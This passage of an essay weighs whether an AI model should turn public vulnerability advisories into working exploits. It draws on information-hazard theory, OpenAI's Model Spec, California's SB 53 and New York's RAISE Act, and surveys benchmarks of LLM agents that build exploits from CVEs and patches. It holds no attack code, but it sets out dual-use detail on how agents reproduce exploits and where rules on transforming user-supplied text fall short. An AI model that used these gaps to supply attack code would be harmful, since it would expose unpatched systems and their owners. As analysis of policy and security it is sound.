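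Warren gave one more reason, which he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could later correct the error, but wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues similarly favor caution when a hazard is uncertain, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. This argument is persuasive for a pathogen. For most software flaws, the two errors are much closer in the harm they cause, because the possible damage is limited and a refusal can leave a defender exposed.

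The Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964 at what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested whether young physicists with recent doctorates could design a credible nuclear weapon without classified information. According to declassified records that the National Security Archive (2025) published, three physicists took part and finished in about three years. The laboratory then told them that their design would have worked.

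Public sources were enough in this experiment, as the user's argument requires, but the people using them were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs and had years to spend and the laboratory's computers. James Frank, who edited the summary report, suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. The physicists also produced only a design, and getting the nuclear material remains the most significant barrier. The experiment therefore supports step 2 for a small group of experts and provides little evidence about anyone else.

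The Department of Energy's handling of the records illustrates an attention hazard. Its reviewers withheld the list of public works that the physicists had consulted. Each work was unclassified, but a reader could have learned from the list which ones to read.

### Which replies succeed

Bostrom concedes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is "no response", because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harm. His paper lists hazards without estimating how common or serious they are, so it cannot show that any particular request is dangerous.

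The easiest reply to the argument from compilation is that most public facts are harmless however they are combined. A street map and a train timetable could help a bomber, but nobody thinks an assistant should refuse to combine them. Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument. Pozen thought the theory essentially valid but found that US agencies had applied it in unfalsifiable ways. An official can always say that some unknown enemy has the other pieces of information. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the 1989 case, has likewise complained about the far-reaching effects of "practical obscurity".

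This reply succeeds against any general claim that compiling public facts is dangerous. It fails when someone can name both the attack that the pieces would complete and the piece that was hard to get. In the opening example, the attack is clearly a break-in through a known flaw, and the hard-to-get piece is clearly working code. Either would be hard to name for a reading list on the history of computer worms.

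Another reply is that secrecy hinders defenders too, and Lewis and colleagues give an example. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, which they said existing antitoxins did not neutralize. They asked to publish without putting its genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was known. But the decision severely limited how many groups could work on a countermeasure and made it harder to find out how dangerous the toxin was. When other laboratories later received strains, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

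Lewis and colleagues conclude that at least limited disclosure may have been better in this case, but they do not extend that conclusion to every pathogen. They think disclosure might need a stronger justification for the 2001 mousepox experiment, whose worst case they consider far graver.

The toxin case supports openness among specialists more than it supports answering everyone. The correction came from laboratories that had received the strains, which is a form of selective access, and it concerned an unpublished sequence. If an assistant declines to explain a published sequence, specialists can still read the source, though they lose time. The reply is therefore a sound argument against refusing verified professionals, and against refusals so broad that nobody can assess a danger properly. It is a much weaker argument for helping an anonymous person with the hardest part of a severe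 attack.

Bostrom has a more general worry, which he calls *norm hazard*, that exceptions to the norms of seeking and reporting the truth might weaken those norms. This may be the strongest reason for an uncompromising policy of openness. He also notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Both points are good reasons to keep an assistant's refusals few and open to outside criticism. They would rule out all refusals only if each one seriously damaged the norms, and an assistant openly declining to write one program seems unlikely to do that.

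One reply is that a refusal can itself show an attacker which information is dangerous. Bostrom says that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. The *Progressive* case ended this way. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. After another letter disclosed the secret, the government gave up, and the magazine published Morland's article in November 1979.

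An assistant's refusal can reveal information, just as a facial expression can. The National Security Archive reports that managers of the Nth Country Experiment made the physicists communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, in case "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" helped them. In the invented example of 1,000 flaws, an assistant that refused to discuss exactly the ten useful ones would effectively publish the list. If it refused to discuss 500, including the ten, an attacker who noticed would still need about 46 days on average to find one that worked. But it would also turn away questions about 490 flaws that were no use against that network.

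This reply works against narrow refusals when the asker does not yet know which item is dangerous. Broader refusals reveal less but hinder honest users more. The reply has almost no force in the opening example, because the user already has a CVE number and a published description of the flaw. They would learn nothing about where to look from a refusal to write the exploit.

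## The middle position: repeating is allowed, adding is not

Some people accept part of each side's argument and hold that an assistant may restate a published advisory, because the reader already has it, but may not supply what the advisory lacks. Part of the appeal is that comparing an answer with its source is often easier than judging the person asking. OpenAI, the California legislature and, in the 1990s, the US State Department all had to decide when a restatement becomes something new, and they reached different answers.

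### OpenAI's rule on information hazards

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from May 2024, leaned toward the view that an assistant may help when the information is already available. *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of the draft, includes the rule "Don't provide information hazards", and the draft ruled out instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Otherwise, it favored answering if the information was "generally easy to find online". This test was stricter than requiring the information to be public, since some published exploits are hard to find.

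In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed splitting the rule into one for information that enables catastrophes and another for information that enables self-harm, because the first needs far more precise compliance and far more resistance to workarounds. A default based on what is easy to find suits neither very well, but a mistake about a pathogen would do the most harm.

The October 27, 2025 edition has no such default. In it, OpenAI (2025) bars the assistant, in any context, from giving "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm. For instance, the assistant may describe methamphetamine in general terms and name its chemical components, but may not give a recipe with exact quantities, temperatures or durations, even in answer to a historical question. If information has both harmful and legitimate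 uses, the assistant should keep to neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and "strategic insights".

This rule sorts answers by how usable they are, whether or not the steps are already in print. It is stricter than the middle position in one respect, because it does not allow an assistant to recite a published recipe from memory.

A related rule from OpenAI goes further. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, the assistant should apply the school formula and answer (about 4.2 cubic meters). If the user adds that they want to build the bomb and buy enough explosives, the assistant should refuse to do the same calculation, even though the formula is public. OpenAI's reason is that helping someone who has announced an illicit purpose would be "an implicit endorsement" of it. This is an objection to step 4 of the user's argument,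 the moral premise.

OpenAI also requires the assistant to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about a person "even if the information is available somewhere online". In one of OpenAI's examples, somebody asks for the email addresses, home addresses, social security numbers and credit card details of all of a company's employees, and the right answer omits the private details even if they have already leaked. The rule protects the same practical obscurity that the Supreme Court recognized in the case about the FBI's criminal records.

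### The transformation exception

The transformation exception lets the assistant repeat restricted material that the user has pasted in or uploaded. The assistant may translate, summarize, format, paraphrase, classify or encode the text, or improve its grammar. In OpenAI's example, the assistant should turn an uploaded alumni directory into a table of names, class years and phone numbers, although it should refuse to find a private number itself.

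OpenAI justifies this position by arguing that if the user already has the content, "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal". It adds that many ordinary tools can translate, spell-check or reformat a text, and that people have good reasons to process unpleasant material, such as to moderate it.

Four limits keep the exception from becoming a general license:

- **No filling of gaps.** The assistant may not create or infer missing parts of the user's restricted content.
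- **No corrections.** It may not clarify or correct instructions for harmful or illicit activities.
- **No fetching.** A link, a reference or a title is not enough. The user has to supply the content itself.
- **No acting.** The exception covers information only, so the assistant may not carry out a forbidden action on the grounds that it is "translating" a text into deeds.

This position makes no exception for good causes either. The assistant refuses to supply the missing part even to a researcher who wants it for legitimate analysis.

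The ban on fetching matters when material is obscure, deleted or behind a paywall, because the user may have heard of a document without being able to get it. It makes little difference when the link leads to a page that anyone can open, since both honest users and attackers can copy the text in a few seconds. Requiring users to supply the text means that they have already done the searching, which reduces the attention hazard of having an assistant point to the right source.

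OpenAI's justification is sound for formatting but weaker for paraphrase. A plain-language version can remove jargon, which Lewis and colleagues saw as a protection, and a spell-checker cannot do that. The rule covers only "limited requests", which gives a model some room to decline, but OpenAI does not define the phrase.

All of this describes intended behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec partly a target and says that the company's models do not yet fully meet it, for instance because training lags behind the text or generalizes in unintended ways.

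### The October 2026 rewrite

OpenAI reorganized the *Model Spec* on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, and firm limits apply only where people need protection.

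The exception is probably still in place. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to it for the December 2025 or August 2026 updates. The note on the October rewrite, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists none either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the red lines were unchanged and that the spec as a whole was similar in practice.

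Mowshowitz did find one addition that bears on published attacks, which is that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. A model that may not write an exploit therefore may not ask another agent to write it. Otherwise, only the emphasis changed. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address. Many such situations arise when a model has to decide whether it would be repeating a published attack or adding to it.

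### California's exclusion for public information

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce *catastrophic risk* and to report serious incidents to the state, but it does not regulate individual answers. The law's definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers developers have to account for.

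A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do this in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

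The legislature then excluded risks from information that a model outputs if the information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model".

**"Information"** covers a model's answers to people but not its actions. If an agent breaks into a power company with a method from a conference talk, the developer cannot rely on the talk being public, because an intrusion is not information. Source code is harder to classify because a program is both a text that people can read and a tool, and the act does not define "information".

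The phrase "substantially similar form" stops a developer from arguing only that the facts were already public somewhere. On a plausible strict reading, a working exploit differs in form from a two-paragraph advisory about the same flaw, and a complete procedure differs in form from the twelve papers that contain its parts. On a looser reading, only the underlying facts have to match, but this would make the word "form" almost pointless, so the stricter reading seems better. A developer could still reasonably argue that a clear explanation of a confusing paper is similar enough in form.

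The phrase also sets no standard for how easy the public version must be to find. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, excluded harms from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". An exploit in an obscure appendix might not have counted as public under that wording, but it probably does under SB 53, so the law doesn't account for the attention hazard.

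The phrase "other than a foundation model" prevents developers from using one another's models as an excuse. Without it, the first company to release a model that explained a dangerous procedure would make that information "publicly accessible", and every later company could point to the first. The act defines a foundation model as any general-purpose model trained on broad data, so a small open-weight model does not count as a public source either. Anthropic's defense of Fable 5, that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, would not meet this test. Whether the law should compare models with the world before AI or the world as it is now is part of the wider dispute over baselines. The wording also leaves a gap, because if someone posts a model's answer on a website, the source is arguably the website.

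In practice, the exclusion matters most for weapons. A chatbot that writes exploit code for a human attacker falls outside the cyberattack route, which requires the model to act without meaningful oversight. Help with a pathogen doesn't require that autonomy, so a developer might have to decide whether an answer resembles something already published.

### New York's causal test

In the form the legislature passed in June 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, defined *critical harm* as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through such a weapon or through a model's own criminal conduct. It had no exclusion for public information, but harm by a human who used the model counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer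 could reasonably have prevented it.

Availability would matter to the first of these conditions. If the attacker could easily have copied the same page from a library, the model was hardly a substantial factor. But if the page had sat unread for ten years and the model found it, explained it and answered forty follow-up questions, the model could be a substantial factor even though every fact was public. California's wording requires comparing two texts, whereas New York's required judging what the help did. What the help did is closer to what matters, but it is much harder to judge in advance, as a developer writing a safety plan has to.

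The contrast is mostly useful for comparing ways to write such a rule. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature had agreed to amend it to follow California's law much more closely.

### The book and the disk

A dispute over encryption in the 1990s concerned how much a change of form can matter. US export rules then treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a license from the State Department. In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes printed source code for a number of ciphers. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and that the export rules did not cover it. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same source code, and the department said he needed a license. Its reason was that each program on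 the disk had its own file, which a user could easily compile into a form that runs.

Karn sued, arguing among other things that it made no sense to control a disk when anyone abroad could type in the pages. In 1996 Charles Richey, a federal judge in Washington, ruled against him. Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's classification of the disk, and that the control did not violate the First Amendment because the government was not trying to suppress the ideas in the code. The ruling therefore did not establish that the disk gave a foreign user anything important. Karn appealed, but the government moved encryption exports to the Commerce Department and in 2000 relaxed the rules so far that the case became moot.

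Another export suggests how much work it takes to turn printed code back into a usable file. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP took its source code out of the United States as printed books, more than 6,000 pages long. By their own account, over 70 people in Europe spent more than 1,000 hours scanning and correcting it. At that rate, about ten minutes a page, a hundred pages of code would take about 17 hours, which a disk would save. That much work might deter a hobbyist, but it would not be a serious obstacle for a foreign intelligence service.

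Karn's disk is a difficult case both for those who would permit all repetition, because it repeated the book exactly and still saved work, and for those who treat every saving of work as dangerous. OpenAI's exception would allow what Karn did, since an assistant that turns a user's photographs of printed code into files is only formatting what the user supplied. Current software can do this in seconds without special access, so the disk would now have almost no advantage over the book.

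### Four requests about one advisory

The table applies each rule to four requests that the user in the opening example might make after pasting in the public advisory: summarize it, explain the flaw, write exploit code, or run the exploit against a server. The export rules concerned encryption, so they apply only by analogy. The SB 53 column assumes that the possible damage is large enough for the law to matter.

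| Request | *Model Spec* draft, May 2024 | *Model Spec*, October 2025 | SB 53's exclusion | Export rules in Karn's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | Answer | Answer | Applies | No license |
| Explain | Answer | Answer, without actionable steps | Applies if a similar explanation is public | No license |
| Write code | Favors answering only if such code is easy to find | Probably decline | Applies only if similar code is public | License for a disk, none for a printout |
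| Run it | Outside the default, which concerns information | Outside the exception, which concerns information | Does not apply | Outside the rules |

RAISE, as the legislature passed it, would put the same question to all four: was the help a substantial factor in the harm?

The rules lead to the same answer about the summary but different answers about the code. Under the *Model Spec*, the answer is only "probably decline" because OpenAI's wording supports both helping and declining. A working exploit is about as actionable as text can be, and it could harm property. But an administrator who tests their own servers does nothing illicit, and OpenAI tells the assistant to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, unless another rule forbids the answer.

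Running an exploit carries different risks from writing one. Attacking a stranger's server is a crime, but running the exploit on the user's own test machine may be safer than handing over the code, since the user learns whether the machine is vulnerable without receiving a program they could use on other machines. None of the rules about repeating and adding account for this, because they classify texts by comparing them with a published original, and an action has no such original.

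### Where the line blurs

Debugging is the most troublesome case because it can look like improving the grammar of text the user supplied. A user pastes in exploit code that crashes and asks what is wrong with it, and the fix may need only a single changed character. OpenAI forbids correcting instructions for harmful or illicit activities, so debugging an exploit for use in an attack falls outside the exception.

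That is the right result when making the correction requires understanding the code. Some security researchers put small deliberate errors into the exploits they publish, so that only people who understand the code can use them. An assistant that repairs such an error removes this safeguard, even though it changes almost none of the text. A missing bracket is different, because any compiler would report it. OpenAI's justification, that ordinary tools could do the same job, supports fixing the bracket but not the planted error. The wording of the rule does not make this distinction, so a model could easily be too strict about missing brackets or too lenient about planted errors.

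Translating between programming languages raises a similar problem. Rewriting a working program from one common language into another is fairly clearly translation, and the result does what the original did. But if the published program depends on software that nobody has used for years, rewriting it for current machines makes an old exploit usable again. Turning a paper's verbal description into a program is further from translation, because the description almost always leaves some choices to whoever writes the program. Those choices are the "missing parts" that OpenAI forbids the assistant to infer.

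The rule is also hard to apply when an assistant combines sources. If a user supplies ten papers and asks for one summary, every sentence of the summary may come from those papers, yet the whole may describe a method that no single paper contained. Checking only the source of each sentence would miss this.

All these cases raise the same problem. Much of what people want to withhold can be derived from the user's own input, so "drawn from the user's own input" cannot mean "derivable from it". A vulnerable program and its patch together determine what the flaw is, and Google's reported framework worked from patches to exploits. In one sense that framework added nothing to public material, but it did work that would otherwise have taken a skilled person. A usable distinction between repeating and adding therefore has to count labor as well as information, and it takes experiments to measure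 how much skilled labor a model saves by writing the code.

OpenAI compares its *Model Spec* with a written constitution, which needs case law because nobody can foresee every dispute. Case law would help with the transformation exception, where one worked example about a broken exploit would settle more than another paragraph of principle. The exception's two examples, the alumni directory and a German translation of a question about where to buy cannabis, are both easy cases. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about many of the examples new in 2026, whose answers are overdetermined and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

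### Rules that depend on who asks

Under a rule about texts, an administrator and a burglar get the same answer. OpenAI also says the assistant should never ask users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse, and a burglar could lie anyway. As OpenAI writes in its account of the *Model Spec*, a model "rarely knows the user's full situation". Applying a rule that depends on who is asking therefore requires evidence from outside the conversation.

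In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity and companies request access for their teams. Its later program, Daybreak, has had two tiers for approved defenders since August, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defensive work and provides general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for tasks including finding vulnerabilities. For the other tier, Daybreak Red, the same entry lists a dedicated model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both tiers are for "explicitly authorized engagements", so an approved defender also needs permission for the specific job.

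OpenAI applies the same approach to biology. According to Releasebot, it released GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for life sciences research, to a limited set of approved customers in October 2026. Both the organization and each user need approval, and approval for the less restricted Rosalind Discovery does not carry over.

These schemes are in slight tension with the *Model Spec*. OpenAI gives its ban on information hazards the highest level of authority, so no message in a conversation can override it, and allows no exception for a good cause. Read literally, the ban would apply even to a verified defender who asks for an exploit. The two can probably be reconciled because a test authorized by the system's owner is not a harmful or illicit activity, and the access programs supply information the model could not otherwise have.

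Anthropic's Project Glasswing was more selective. In April 2026 the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it only to organizations it had chosen, so that they could secure their own software. Launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. A lone administrator with two hundred servers could not have qualified just by proving their identity.

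Verification reduces the malicious share of askers, $m$ in the earlier formula, without changing the other terms. In the invented example, helping everyone adds three successful attacks. If checks turned away eight of the ten malicious askers at random, the expected addition would fall to 0.6. The checks might prevent more attacks than this, because the attackers best able to obtain a false identity probably also need the least help. They might prevent fewer if criminals buy or steal verified accounts, or if an approved employee attacks their employer. The checks would also turn away some of the 990 honest askers, especially volunteers and people whose documents a company does not accept.

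Under such a scheme, whether the advisory is public hardly affects the decision. The assistant may help a verified defender with an unpublished flaw and refuse to give an unverified user an exploit for a well-known one. Publication could still affect how strict the checks need to be, since strict checks achieve little when every penetration tester already has the code.

Identity is also weaker evidence than permission. Anthropic's usage policy, which applies to both verified and unverified customers, forbids exploiting vulnerabilities in systems without authorization but supports security work that the system's owner has agreed to. The administrator in the opening example meets that condition for their own two hundred servers but not for the supplier's server, and a passport check would give the same result in both cases.

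## How much a model adds when it turns a published description into working code

Administrators read CVE entries to learn which software to update, but attackers read them too. Most cyberattacks use known vulnerabilities that the victim has not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies are often slow to patch because they have to test each fix for crashes, and many fixes require downtime. Until they patch, their machines are vulnerable to a publicly known flaw, but an attacker still needs an exploit.

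### From a CVE entry to a working exploit

A CVE entry leaves out much of what an exploit writer needs. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) notes that public vulnerability databases often lack the vulnerable code, instructions for setting it up, a working exploit and any way to check that an exploit worked. Advisories exist mainly to alert administrators, and researchers often keep exploit code confidential for ethical reasons.

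Anyone who wants a working exploit has to install the exact version of the software that has the flaw, because the current version has been fixed. They also need a test environment, which for a web application can mean a database, user accounts and several other services. They work out the details that the published description omits, write code, run it, find out why it failed and try again. When the code appears to work, they still have to check that this particular flaw caused the result, usually by running the same code against the patched version, where it should fail.

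Estimates of how long it takes to turn a published description into working code by hand vary widely. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, say it often takes days or weeks per flaw. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which security experts spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 memory flaws in Linux, or about ten hours each.

Attackers can skip some of the work because the victim has already installed the vulnerable version. But an attacker without a test copy must do the trial and error on the victim's machine, where a failed attempt may crash the program or alert the victim.

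Experiments also differ in what they count as success. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that earlier benchmarks typically required only a proof of concept, not a full exploit. People loosely use "exploit" both for code that crashes a browser and for code that takes control of it, but crashing it is much easier.

### GPT-4 with and without the description

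In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test that later researchers often cite. They collected 15 known open-source software flaws that they could reproduce themselves, and set up isolated copies of the vulnerable programs. Their agent was a 91-line program that let a model browse web pages, search the web, use a terminal, and write and run code.

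Given the public description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five tries. A single try succeeded 40% of the time on average. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%).

The drop from 87% to 7% measures how much the description helped GPT-4, but the user's argument is about how much the model helps a person who already has the description. That person's chance of success without help is $p_0$ in the earlier formula, and Fang and colleagues did not measure it because they did not test any people. They estimated that an exploit cost about $8.80 with the agent and $25 with a human expert, but the $25 assumes that an expert earns $50 an hour and needs half an hour per flaw. If a flaw took as long as the ones in Linux did, the expert would cost about $500.

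Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases, a third of the total, but it could exploit only one of those flaws. This suggests that the description helped the model build the exploit as well as find the flaw, though five cases are too few to be sure.

In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) rejected the conclusions soon after they appeared and called the agent's access to web search a critical piece of information. An agent that can search may find somebody else's exploit, in which case the model's contribution is mostly retrieval. GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended, so memory from training cannot explain the result. Web search might explain it, because those flaws were already public when the agent ran.

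### Larger tests in 2025

Ullah and colleagues tested far more flaws with CVE-GENIE, a system in which separate AI agents gather the published material, rebuild the vulnerable software, write an exploit and check that it works. The 841 flaws were published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the training cutoffs of the system's models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of them (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. It reproduced 73% of the flaws in code libraries, which are usually easy to install, but only 6 of 34 in desktop applications.

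In 2025 the software around the model mattered a great deal. When Ullah and colleagues gave all the work to a single o3 agent with the same tools, it reproduced none of 15 flaws. The comparison favors CVE-GENIE, because the researchers had picked flaws that CVE-GENIE reproduced consistently. Still, someone with only a chatbot and an advisory would probably have had a success rate well below the 51%.

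Liu and colleagues got worse results on web applications. They screened 20 agents on three flaws, then tested the best three on 80 flaws, pairing each agent with three models. Each agent received the application's source code and the CVE description and had to do the rest itself. The best pairing succeeded on 22.5% of the flaws when given three tries and on 10% when given one.

The agents did fairly well on simple libraries but consistently failed on applications that needed several services running together. In a separate test, the researchers told the agents the exact file and line of each flaw. The best pairing produced code that ran without errors in 70% of cases but triggered the flaw in only 21%, so writing code that ran was not the main obstacle.

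Some of these failures are weak evidence of what attackers can do. Liu and colleagues did not let the agents use a browser, so the agents could not log in to an application as a person would. Many runs also failed because the agent could not set up the vulnerable application, which on a real target is already running. CVE-GENIE's agents likewise used up their budget setting up the software in dozens of cases.

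The two success rates are hard to compare because CVE-GENIE also had the patches and advisories, and many of the flaws it was tested on were in libraries. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers in the field and found that their evaluation methods often could not be compared.

### Better systems and better models in 2026

Some of the progress since then has come from better software around the models. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the group behind the web study, describes a system that separates planning from debugging. When an exploit fails, the system first determines whether the plan was wrong or only the code. It reproduced 82.9% of 387 flaws in JavaScript packages and 54.3% of 230 flaws in a more varied set.

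*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) avoided the set-up problem by having an AI agent write a small new application around each vulnerable package. Shaikh took 603 flaws from the CVE-GENIE collection and graded how far each attack got, instead of recording only success or failure. FORGE at least triggered 409 of the flaws, at an average cost of $1.50 per flaw. These included 182 that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce, often because it could not build the original software.

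Triggering a flaw is a weaker result than full compromise, however. FORGE built working applications for 424 flaws and achieved full compromise, such as running its own commands on the server, in only 33 of them. At $1.50 for each of the 603 flaws, each full compromise cost about $27. Shaikh also designed the applications to be exploitable, and they lacked the defenses of real deployments. The grading rules did not allow the top grade for some types of flaw. FORGE's results therefore show what a flaw permits in favorable conditions, and Shaikh warns that they do not show what it would permit in a hardened system.

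Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, did much better on harder targets. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested it on *N-days*, publicly known flaws that only some users have patched. They gave the model patches, which can reveal a flaw to anyone who compares the program before and after the patch.

The first test used 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview had no internet access, and the researchers withheld the advisories and removed the tests that Mozilla's developers had published with each fix, so there was no exploit to copy. The model made the unpatched program crash for 14 of the 18 flaws. For eight of them, it also wrote an exploit that ran the attacker's own code. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours.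 Mozilla had published the fix for that first flaw 18 days before it released the patched browser.

The second test used 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the model had to work from the compiled programs and a short advisory for each flaw. It used 18 of the flaws to crash the system and eight to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user account. None of the other Claude models in the test built an exploit that gained full control. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in all, about $2,000 each, and Axios reports that the slowest took 5.7 hours.

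These results also have limits. The Firefox test ran only the browser's JavaScript component. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which they tested. Anthropic had turned off its models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what they would do for a user. Capability is the relevant measure for deciding whether an assistant should help.

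Anthropic was testing its own models, but outside benchmarks gave similar results. For ExploitBench, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd collected 41 old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved the highest grade, running arbitrary code, on 21 of them. No other model did so in the standard set-up. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test with 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, exploited 15.

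Most attempts in ExploitGym failed, and its developers write that exploitation "remains challenging". One reason is that many of the flaws may not allow an attacker to run code at all. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites the developers' estimate that 60–70% of the flaws allow it, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of those. The models also had only two hours per flaw.

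| Experiment | What the system received | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | Description, web search | Exploiting the flaw in any of five tries | 13 of 15 |
| Ullah and colleagues, CVE-GENIE | CVE entry, with any linked patch, advisory or exploit | An exploit that passes automated checks | 428 of 841 |
| Liu and colleagues, best pairing | Description, source code | Completing the whole process in any of three tries | 18 of 80 |
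| Shaikh, FORGE | Published details, simplified application | At least triggering the flaw | 409 of 603 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Patch, no advisory | Running the attacker's code | 8 of 18 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Patch, short advisory | Full control of the machine | 8 of 21 |
| *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview | Description, source code, input that triggers the flaw | Running the attacker's code within two hours | 157 of 898 |

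The 87% from 2024 is the highest rate in the table, but GPT-4 was tested on easier targets and was not a better exploit writer than Mythos Preview. Many of the 15 flaws that Fang and colleagues chose were common, fairly simple ones in web software, whereas an exploit for a browser engine or operating system kernel must defeat several layers of protection.

### Building exploits and finding flaws

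Some security experts suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Anthropic's case for restricting the model fails if older models can largely do the same things. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and considered exploit development separately from finding flaws.

The review supports Anthropic on exploit development. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and those two were about equally good. Others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

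The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one large organizations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners.

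Somebody has already found the flaw behind a published attack, so a user with the advisory is asking for an exploit, the task where models' improvement is clearest. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5, the successor Anthropic released in June, as modestly better again.

### What the description supplies and what the model supplies

*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of information from the effect of the system using it. The study tested agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications. Agents that could only interact with the running application exploited 10% of the flaws. A single agent that also had the source code and each flaw's type and location exploited 17.5%. A team of specialized agents with the same information exploited 30%.

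On 40 flaws, these rates correspond to four, seven and twelve successes, so the exact proportions could easily be due to chance. But success rose both when a similar kind of agent had better information and when better agents had the same information. Ullah and colleagues also found that CVE-GENIE did worse with less information. Of the 15 flaws it normally reproduced every time, it still reproduced 11 without the advisory, 10 without the patch and 9 with only the description.

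Turning a published description into a working exploit therefore takes skill. When a user says that an attack is public, this may be true of the description but not of the code. Mozilla's 18 fixes were fully public, and all the Claude models in the test read them. Mythos Preview was better able to turn them into working exploits, while none of the other models built more than two.

Even public code can need much more work before it becomes a usable attack. In the Firefox test, Claude Opus 4.8 produced crashes for 11 flaws but turned only two into exploits. In ExploitGym, the models started with an input that already triggered the flaw, which is roughly what a public proof of concept provides, and still failed more often than not. Under the older CVSS scale, these flaws would have been rated "Proof-of-Concept", and a working exploit would have raised them to "Functional".

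The price of an exploit is a poor guide to how much the model adds. Xiao and colleagues say that defenders have assumed an expert needs weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. At the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed, two weeks of full-time work would cost $4,000, so getting the exploit from a model for $2,000 would save only half the cost for someone who can hire the expert. But few people can do such work, and fewer would do it for a criminal.

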